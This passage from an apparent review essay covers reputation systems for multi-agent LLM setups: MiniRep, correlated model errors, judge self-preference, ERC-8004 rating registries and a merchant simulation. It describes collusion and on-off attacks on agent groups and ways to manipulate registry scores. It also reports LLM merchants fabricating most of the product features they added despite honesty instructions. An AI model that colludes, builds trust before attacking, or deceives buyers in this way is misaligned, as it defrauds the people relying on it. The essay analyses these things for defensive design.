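5. It selects some of the agents, seven out of ten in the experiments, and combines their answers by weight.
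6. Once the answer is final, it updates every agent's record for the next question.

If each attacker's answer in the circle example has a quality 0.5 below the median and a risk value of 0.1, the adjustment is e^(−1.5 − 0.8), or about 0.1. If the honest agents keep their full weight, the attackers need records worth 23 times as much as the honest agents' records, up from 2.3 times without the adjustment. An agent that MiniRep blocks keeps less than a hundred-thousandth of its historical weight.

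MiniRep's attack detector can flag at most 30% of the agents on any question. In the experiments, that is three out of ten, which is also the number of malicious agents. An operator would have to guess this number, as with the number of agents that SentinelNet ignores.

The limit for a clone group of *m* agents is the weight of its strongest member multiplied by 1 + 0.15(√*m* − 1). Three equal copies together count as 1.11 agents, and a hundred copies as 2.35. An attacker therefore gains little from running many copies of one model, as long as the system knows which model each agent uses. Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry supplies this information, so MiniRep depends on the kind of central authority that Douceur considered necessary.

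The update keeps a long-term and a recent average of each agent's quality. Like TrustGuard's rating, the recent average falls faster than it rises. An answer of quality 0.2 lowers it from 0.8 to 0.62, while an answer of quality 0.8 raises it from 0.2 only to 0.25. A flagged agent stays restricted for at least three questions, and its record of suspicious behaviour fades faster after a run of good answers.

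### What the experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks from each of three datasets. MATH contains competition mathematics, HumanEval Pro contains Python programming tasks, and GoEmotions asks which emotions a short text expresses. The agents ran on seven different models. Four mixtures of strong and weak models, four choices of which agents to corrupt and seven attacks gave 112 conditions per dataset. The attacks were as follows:

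| Attack | What the malicious agents do |
|---|---|
| Random coordinated | All give the same randomly chosen wrong answer |
| Optimised coordinated | Search for the wrong answer likely to do the most damage |
| Diverse collusion | Support the same wrong conclusion with different proposals |
| On-off | Behave well for 30 tasks, then attack on every later one |
| Adaptive | Behave well for 30 tasks, then attack with only some of their number at a time |
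| Arithmetic operator | Change one arithmetic operation in an honest answer |
| Boundary value | Change a limit or constant in an honest answer |

They compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including a plain majority vote, the Beta rating and a version of EigenTrust. The table gives average scores in per cent, with the best of the seven in each case:

| | No attack: best other method | No attack: MiniRep | Attack: best other method | Attack: MiniRep |
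|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, accuracy | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| HumanEval Pro, programs that pass all tests | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| GoEmotions, exact matches | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| GoEmotions, F1 (partial credit) | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |

MiniRep's clearest success is on MATH, but its lead there is about the same with an attack (7.6 percentage points) as without one (7.5). Under attack, MiniRep lost 4.8 points and the Beta rating lost only 0.9. MiniRep seems to be better at choosing among answers in general, probably because of the verifier. Every method that kept records received the verifier's scores after each task, but only MiniRep used them before choosing the current answer. As with RAPS, the experiments didn't test a version that checks answers but keeps no records, so they don't show how much the records contribute.

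The Beta rating's small loss also weakens the argument against transfer, since a formula from 2002 worked well against attackers once a verifier scored each agent's answers. The experiments were a weaker test of EigenTrust, which normally takes peers' ratings of one another as input. Here every agent received the same feedback about every other, so there was no network of trust to analyse.

MiniRep limits attackers mainly by reducing their weight, because its detector misses most malicious answers. The detector flagged about 35% of malicious answers and 9% of other answers on MATH, and about 10% and 5% on HumanEval Pro. On MATH, at least one malicious answer reached the selected group in 51% of attacked tasks with MiniRep and 31% with the Beta rating. In those cases, the final answer matched a malicious one 26% of the time with MiniRep and 41% with the Beta rating. Multiplying these averages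 suggests that attackers got their answer accepted in about 13% of attacked tasks under either method.

The on-off attack comes closest to the circle example. In one mixture of models on HumanEval Pro, MiniRep solved 81% or 82% of tasks under this attack, compared with 78% to 81% for the best other method and 45% to 48% for a plain majority vote. MiniRep's lead over the best other method is therefore one to three tasks. But these attackers misbehaved on 70 tasks in a row, long enough for every rating to reflect it. An agent that misbehaves only once, on the most important question, would be a harder test.

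When nobody attacked, MiniRep did worse than a plain majority vote on HumanEval Pro and on GoEmotions F1. The GoEmotions results also reflect a difference in procedure, because MiniRep chooses one agent's complete set of labels while the other methods combine labels from several agents. Majority voting was the best of the seven other methods on MATH without an attack, so past records alone did not improve on equal votes there. When all the agents ran on weaker models, MiniRep's average MATH score under attack was 35.7%, slightly below the Beta rating's 36.0%.

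Zhang and colleagues do not claim statistical significance, and the 112 conditions all reuse the same 100 tasks. They also ran no rounds of debate, and every method worked from the same stored first answers. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means no agent could pressure another into changing its answer, so the experiments leave out the attacks that the paper's argument against transfer relies on.

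### Copies are not independent witnesses

A majority vote is powerful when voters make independent mistakes. If three agents are each right 82% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 91% of the time. Agents whose errors coincide add much less. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the usual correction, in which *N* votes with an average correlation of ρ are worth

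*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.6, ten votes are worth 1.6, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.7.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured error correlations among 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no task, such as judging whether a program is correct. Repeated runs of the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a majority vote of three runs was hardly better than a single run. Openly available models from different families still had a correlation of about 0.6. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, if each agent is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, the majority is still wrong 14% of the time, however many agents vote.

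Other measurements also show that different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even if they came from different companies. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found error correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 among three models, which kept the accuracy of their majority vote below the 91% expected if their errors were independent.

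A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

These findings support MiniRep's limit on exact copies, but the limit may be too narrow. In the experiments, Qwen-Max, Qwen-Plus and Qwen-Flash counted as three separate groups, although all belong to one model family. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images and found average error correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Five of the 17 models came from one family. By the formula above, five votes with a correlation of 0.67 are worth about 1.4, but an ordinary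 vote counts them as five.

Bugaud also tried giving each family a single vote. On one benchmark, this correctly answered 26% of the questions that the best model got right but the usual weighted vote got wrong. Those questions were only 2.5% of the total, though, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points on a much larger set of easy questions, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Reducing the weight of large families less sharply improved results slightly on all three benchmarks. That rule counts five equal models from one family as about 2.6 models, whereas MiniRep's limit would count five copies as 1.2.

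Family may not be the right way to group agents. After controlling for ability and task type, Li and Hai found no clear link between models being in the same family and making the same errors on items they should have rejected. Measuring how often agents err together would be safer than relying on their names, but it requires questions with known answers.

Voting can work despite correlated errors if the wrong answers differ from one another. If three of ten agents find the right number and the other seven each give a different wrong one, the right number wins with three votes. Coordinated attackers exploit the same effect. If three of them agree on a wrong number while two agents are right and the other five each make a different mistake, the attackers win without any advantage from their records.

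*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) therefore proposes examining the agents' reasoning instead of counting their answers. This helps only if the auditor doesn't share the agents' mistakes.

### Judges that favour their own model's answers

An auditor that runs on the same model as the agent it audits is not independent either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 medical questions, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight had this bias, and revealing the names reduced it only slightly.

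A model may rank its own answers highly simply because they are good, so tests for self-preference should compare how different judges rate the same answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticises earlier measurements for confusing self-preference with answer quality.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that judges have a similar bias towards other models from their own family. The bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points in four older families. Judges tended to favour text that they found more predictable, and allowing for this reduced the measured family effect by 61%. Hiding names may do so little because the judge still finds the wording familiar.

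Judges don't always favor their own model family or their own answers. A Qwen judge in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) was 2.78% harsher on its own family than other judges were. *UDA* (2025) reports biases from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, so some models underrated their own answers. A designer therefore has to measure each auditor's bias instead of applying a standard correction.

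Such a bias carries over into ratings. Suppose an auditor approves 80% of one agent's messages but 87% of equally good messages from an agent of its own family. The estimated failure rates for the two agents then settle at 20% and 13%. If all agents and auditors run on one model, as in RAPS, no agent gains an advantage this way, but shared misconceptions remain a problem.

An auditor can also misjudge agents that are better than it is. If it grades them against its own answers, its ratings partly measure how closely they resemble it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the standard for grading others, weaker models received credit for sharing its mistakes, especially if they came from the same company. More accurate models lost credit on questions that the judge got wrong.

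MiniRep may have this problem too, because its verifier is a modified Qwen model and three of the seven models in its experiments are from the Qwen family. Training the verifier to recognise correct answers may have removed any preference, but Zhang and colleagues do not report testing this.

### Good at one task, poor at another

Forwarding one packet is much like forwarding the next, so a node's record is a reasonable guide to its future behaviour. A language-model agent may solve an equation in one message and write a program in the next. Zhang and colleagues ranked their seven models separately on each dataset, from best to worst:

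| Rank | GoEmotions | MATH | HumanEval Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen-Max | Kimi | Qwen-Max |
| 2 | Qwen-Flash | MiniMax | Qwen-Plus |
| 3 | GLM | Qwen-Plus | GLM |
| 4 | Qwen-Plus | Qwen-Max | Qwen-Flash |
| 5 | DeepSeek | GLM | DeepSeek |
| 6 | Kimi | Qwen-Flash | Kimi |
| 7 | MiniMax | DeepSeek | MiniMax |

Kimi and MiniMax rank first and second in mathematics but are the bottom two in both other tasks. The rank correlation between GoEmotions and MATH is −0.5, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, but a system that carried records over from GoEmotions to MATH would give the least weight to the two models that are best at mathematics. MiniRep's experiments avoid this problem because each run uses only one dataset.

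A model can rank low on one task and first on another, even when the tasks look alike. Among the 17 models in Bugaud's study, LLaVA-NeXT ranked 11th on a general benchmark of questions about images and 15th on questions about text in images, but first on questions requiring several steps of reasoning.

The obvious remedy is to rate each kind of task separately, much as CORE does for routing and forwarding, but each rating then rests on fewer observations. If an agent fails 20% of 30 tasks, a single Beta rating has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the tasks are split evenly among three kinds, each rating has a standard deviation of about 0.12. Detecting an agent that turns bad at one kind of task takes longer, because relevant observations arrive less often. Someone also has to decide which tasks belong together. If the categories are too broad, an attacker can earn a good record on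 easy questions and then be trusted with a difficult one.

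## Public reputation for agents with different owners

The agents in RAPS and MiniRep work as a team, and whoever runs the team can audit every message. Agents can also meet as strangers. For example, a company's purchasing agent may find a seller's agent in a public directory, pay it for a piece of work and never deal with it again. The buyer then has little first-hand evidence, as on BitTorrent, so it needs reports from earlier customers, stored where the seller cannot edit them.

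ERC-8004 is a draft standard for storing such reports on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers copy and no single party can rewrite. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the standard in *ERC-8004* as an addition to Agent2Agent, a protocol agents use to exchange messages and tasks, because Agent2Agent assumes that the two sides already trust each other. The standard went live on Ethereum in January 2026. In *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, Singh (2026) counts more than twenty networks that now have it.

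### What the registries record

The standard defines three registries, which are programs that run on the blockchain:

| Registry | What it stores | Who can add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number for each agent, its owner, and a link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services | Anyone who registers an agent |
| Reputation | Ratings of agents | Any account except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators |
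| Validation | Results of checks on particular pieces of work | A validator that the agent's owner has asked |

Only the first two are in general use. According to Singh, the developers withdrew the Validation Registry to rework it, so customers who want an independent check must arrange one with a particular provider.

A rating is a number with up to two tags that name what it measures, such as "quality" or "speed". It can also link to a file with details of the task and proof of payment. The registry takes the reviewer's address from the transaction itself, so an account can't submit a rating under another account's address, as Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* explains. The reviewer can later revoke the rating, but it stays on the public record.

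In the first draft, an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to rate it. A later draft from Ethereum kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed registry has neither rule. Authorisation could not prevent false praise, because a dishonest owner could authorise its own accounts, but it did stop strangers from rating an agent that had never worked for them. Now anyone can post a false accusation about any agent, but an agent can no longer block a critical review by withholding authorisation.

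The registry stores second-hand evidence and leaves both the reputation rating of each agent and the trust rating of each reviewer to its users. Under Ethereum's draft, separate services are expected to provide these ratings. A program can request an average from the registry, but has to list the reviewers to include.

Quicknode's directory of agents averages only ratings between 0 and 100 that have certain tags, and it penalises feedback from accounts with little history. It also lowers an agent's reliability score if reviewers often revoke their ratings of it. An attacker may therefore be able to lower a competitor's score by rating it from many accounts and then revoking the ratings.

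### How much of the feedback rests on real dealings

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three networks up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
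| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal of the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most agent registrations contain little more than a name. On Ethereum, 53% of registered agents had no description file, and 446 transactions created almost half of all the agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites another study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations but little activity.

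Almost none of the ratings link to a payment or a task, but the link is optional, so the reviewers may still have used the agents. Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment used by x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for services over the web. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Some of the others may have used free services or paid in another way, but a reader of the registry cannot tell them from reviewers who made up their ratings.

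To find Sybil attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced the first money each reviewer's account received back to its source, and flagged accounts that shared a source. This evidence is indirect, because a service that funds its users' accounts, or an exchange from which many people withdraw money, could also link unrelated reviewers. But the behaviour of the largest groups supports the suspicion, since their members rated many agents one after another and reused the same scores and tags. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

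The flagged ratings raised some scores and lowered others. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by a median of 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain.

Even honest ratings are hard to average, because reviewers use different scales. On Ethereum, ratings with the tag "review" mix scores out of 5 with scores out of 100. On Base, the tag "revenues" holds amounts that average about 1,640. The registry also accepts almost any number, so one reviewer can move an agent's average anywhere. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, a single new rating of

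(*n* + 1)*x* − *nm*

changes the mean to *x*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce this to 0.

A limit of 100 on each rating would prevent that, but most agents have so few ratings that an attacker hardly needs extreme values. An agent with four ratings that average 80 reaches 90 after four false ratings of 100. On all three networks, the median agent needed only one false rating to reach 90.

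A rating costs about 5.5 cents in fees on Ethereum and 0.27 cents on Base. Xiong and colleagues found that the median payment they could attribute to an individual agent on Base was 70 cents, 259 times the fee. But past payments don't show what an attacker would gain by changing a score, and the researchers did not examine whether manipulated scores caused anyone to lose money.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry require evidence of a payment or task, fix a scale for each tag and use the median instead of the mean. They would also limit the influence of each reviewer and of accounts funded from the same source. The median would stop a single extreme rating from deciding the result. However, rated agents have only two to seven ratings on average, so an attacker could supply the majority with just a few ratings.

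Proof of payment would help more, but it has the same weakness as TrustChain's signed records, which two accomplices can produce together. An owner can pay its own agent from a second account, lose only the fees and post a favourable review with a genuine receipt. Measuring trust as a flow, as Bazaar does, would give such payments little weight, but it requires a chain of past dealings connecting the buyer to the reviewer. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that most feedback comes from ordinary user accounts and that agents rarely rate one another, so these chains are rare.

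### When the agent behind a name changes

Ratings are attached to an agent's name, so they may not help a customer predict how the program behind that name will behave now. The owner can replace the model, rewrite the prompt or connect different tools without changing the ratings. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, an AI developer called this a big gap because agents can behave very differently depending on the model. The owner can also sell the identity along with its ratings.

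A good record helps customers predict an agent's behaviour and gives its owner something to lose. Replacing the agent's model makes the prediction less reliable, but the owner still has a name to protect and a reason to test the new model first. A sale can undermine both the prediction and the incentive, because the new owner may have bought the name to exploit it. This is an on-off attack that uses a reputation the previous owner earned.

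A reputation system could start a new record for each version of an agent. Honest owners would then have to rebuild their reputations after every update, and dishonest ones could escape a bad record by releasing a new version. A compromise is to keep the old record but give it less weight.

Suppose an agent has completed 100 tasks without a failure, so the counts in its Beta rating are (1, 101). It then switches to a model that fails every task. If the old record counts in full, the agent's estimated failure rate reaches 0.75 after 302 failures. If both counts are cut to a tenth of their value at the switch, the rate reaches 0.75 after 31 failures.

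An agent with counts of (101, 1) still has an estimated failure rate of 0.99 after the reduction, but it then needs only 4 successes to fall below the threshold, compared with 33 without it. After a second update, one success is enough. The system would therefore have to limit how often an owner can reduce a record this way.

Customers also have to find out that the agent has changed. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an identity should include the operator, the model or software version, the permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes a cryptographic proof that an agent holds an approved model's hash, a short fingerprint of the model. But the hash would stay the same if the owner changed the prompt or tools. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* makes identities non-transferable, which prevents an open sale, although an owner could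 presumably still hand over the account's keys.

### Separate records for separate kinds of work

Even an agent that never changes can be good at one task and poor at another. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. After each task, a verifier records on the card the result, how it was checked, and the strength of that check, meaning how informative it is and how hard it is to cheat. An automated scan of a program's code ranks lowest, running tests ranks higher, and an expert's attempt to break the program ranks highest.

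Customers use the relevant card to choose an agent, decide what data and tools it may access and set the deposit that it forfeits if it does poor work. In the paper's example, a customer needs a security audit of a program that handles 10 million dollars and can choose between two agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 500 tasks, 92% successful | 50 tasks, 88% successful |
| Security audits | 10 tasks, checked by automated scanners | 30 tasks, 85% successful, checked by experts |

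A single score for all work would favour A. The security cards favour B, which has done more audits under stricter checks.

Chishti and colleagues describe one invented scenario and report no experiment testing the design. They also leave open a central part of the calculation, which is how much more a result should count when the check was stronger. A ranking of checks does not determine how many automated scans are worth one expert review. B's record is also short, as tends to happen when each kind of work has a separate record.

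Chishti and colleagues list several other unsolved problems, including how newcomers can build a record and how to deal with agents that learn to pass known tests. An agent could also collude with its verifier, so they suggest choosing verifiers at random.

### Whether a penalty changes an agent's behaviour

Exclusion can deter the owner of a selfish node because the owner loses a service. But a language-model agent doesn't keep the money it earns, so a bad rating may not influence it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market based on the catalogues of 3,350 real brands.

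Each market had 30 merchants, and language models wrote their product listings. Each merchant saw its rivals' listings and some of a product's true features, and could add features to its own listing. The researchers counted an added feature as a fabrication if it was not in the product's full record. They used Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models may behave differently.

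When the merchants were told to win at all costs, between 43% and 93% of the features they added were false, even though they were also told to be honest. The share depended on the model and the wording of the honesty instruction. Language models acting as buyers chose a listing with one invented feature over the honest version at least 80% of the time.

The platform in this market cannot check the features. It sees only complaints, and some of these come from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues propose a rule called CARP, which lowers a merchant's rating after each round by

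*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

*r* is the merchant's current rating from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and *D* is its complaint rate. The platform sets the overall severity of the penalty, *c*, and ignores complaint rates up to τ. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake and τ was 7.5%, so honest merchants normally received no penalty. Ratings also recovered a little each round.

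With λ at 3.6, a merchant with the highest rating loses 4.6 times as much as one with the lowest for the same complaint rate. The reasoning is that buyers check a trusted merchant's claims less carefully, so each complaint probably reflects more lies.

Honest merchants kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under the Beta rating and 91% under a constant penalty. CARP also did best on a combined measure of misled buyers and honest merchants' lost sales. This result partly reflects the simulation's design, in which buyers complained less about trusted merchants, as CARP assumes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a platform could not estimate this effect from complaints alone.

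A careful liar can also keep its complaint rate just below τ. Yang and colleagues calculate that such a liar would do little harm, 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that the harm would rise to 0.125 if mistaken complaints were four times as common.

To find out whether the merchants themselves became more honest, the researchers compared four groups:

| Group | Penalty | Text added to the prompt | Share of added features that were false |
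|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | None | Baseline |
| 2 | No | A general request to reflect | Almost the same as in group 1 |
| 3 | Yes | The same general request | Almost the same as in group 2 |
| 4 | Yes | A note about ratings and sales, called SPARC | 17 to 62 percentage points lower than in group 2 |

SPARC is a note added to a merchant's prompt after the merchant's rating has fallen. It contains instructions to watch ratings and sales and to reconsider behaviour that may have reduced them, but doesn't mention honesty. For the results in the table, the note stayed in the prompt for the remaining rounds. When it didn't stay and appeared only after a fall, merchants went back to lying once their ratings had recovered.

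The penalty alone therefore had almost no effect on what the merchants wrote, even though they could see their ratings. Yang and colleagues interpret the honesty in group 4 as self-interest, because merchants lied freely when there was no penalty. The experiment does not establish this, since no group received the SPARC note without a penalty. Yang and colleagues also report that a version of the note shown in every round made merchants more honest even when lying carried no penalty. The merchants may have been responding to the text, and the penalty may only have determined when they saw it. The wording also mattered, because fabrication remained near 50% with a prompt that explained in every round how lying reduces ratings and sales.

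Reputation can also increase cooperation through the choice of partners. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons*, let language-model agents judge one another from their own dealings and from gossip, then decide which connections to keep. This sustained cooperation in two scenarios and isolated exploitative agents. Cooperation could increase even if those agents never changed their behaviour, because their partners could drop them. The agents preferred to share positive gossip, which, as in CORE, does little to warn others about a bad partner.

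### Agents and their owners

When agents in a market have different owners, the platform controls the penalty, but each owner controls its agent's prompt. The platform cannot make a merchant add the SPARC note, and an owner who profits from false listings has no reason to add it.

The penalty can still work through the owner, even if the agent never reacts to its rating. An owner who loses sales can rewrite the prompt, switch to another model or check each listing before publishing it. As with the owner of a selfish node, this is worthwhile only if the lost business exceeds the gain from misbehaving. The owner can also abandon the name and register another, so the penalty cannot exceed what a newcomer has to give up.

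To test whether an agent responds to its rating, researchers can hold the prompt fixed and change only the penalty, as in groups 2 and 3. To test whether owners respond, they would have to let people or companies choose their agents, revise them over time, and bear the losses themselves. The merchants in Yang and colleagues' simulation had no such owners.
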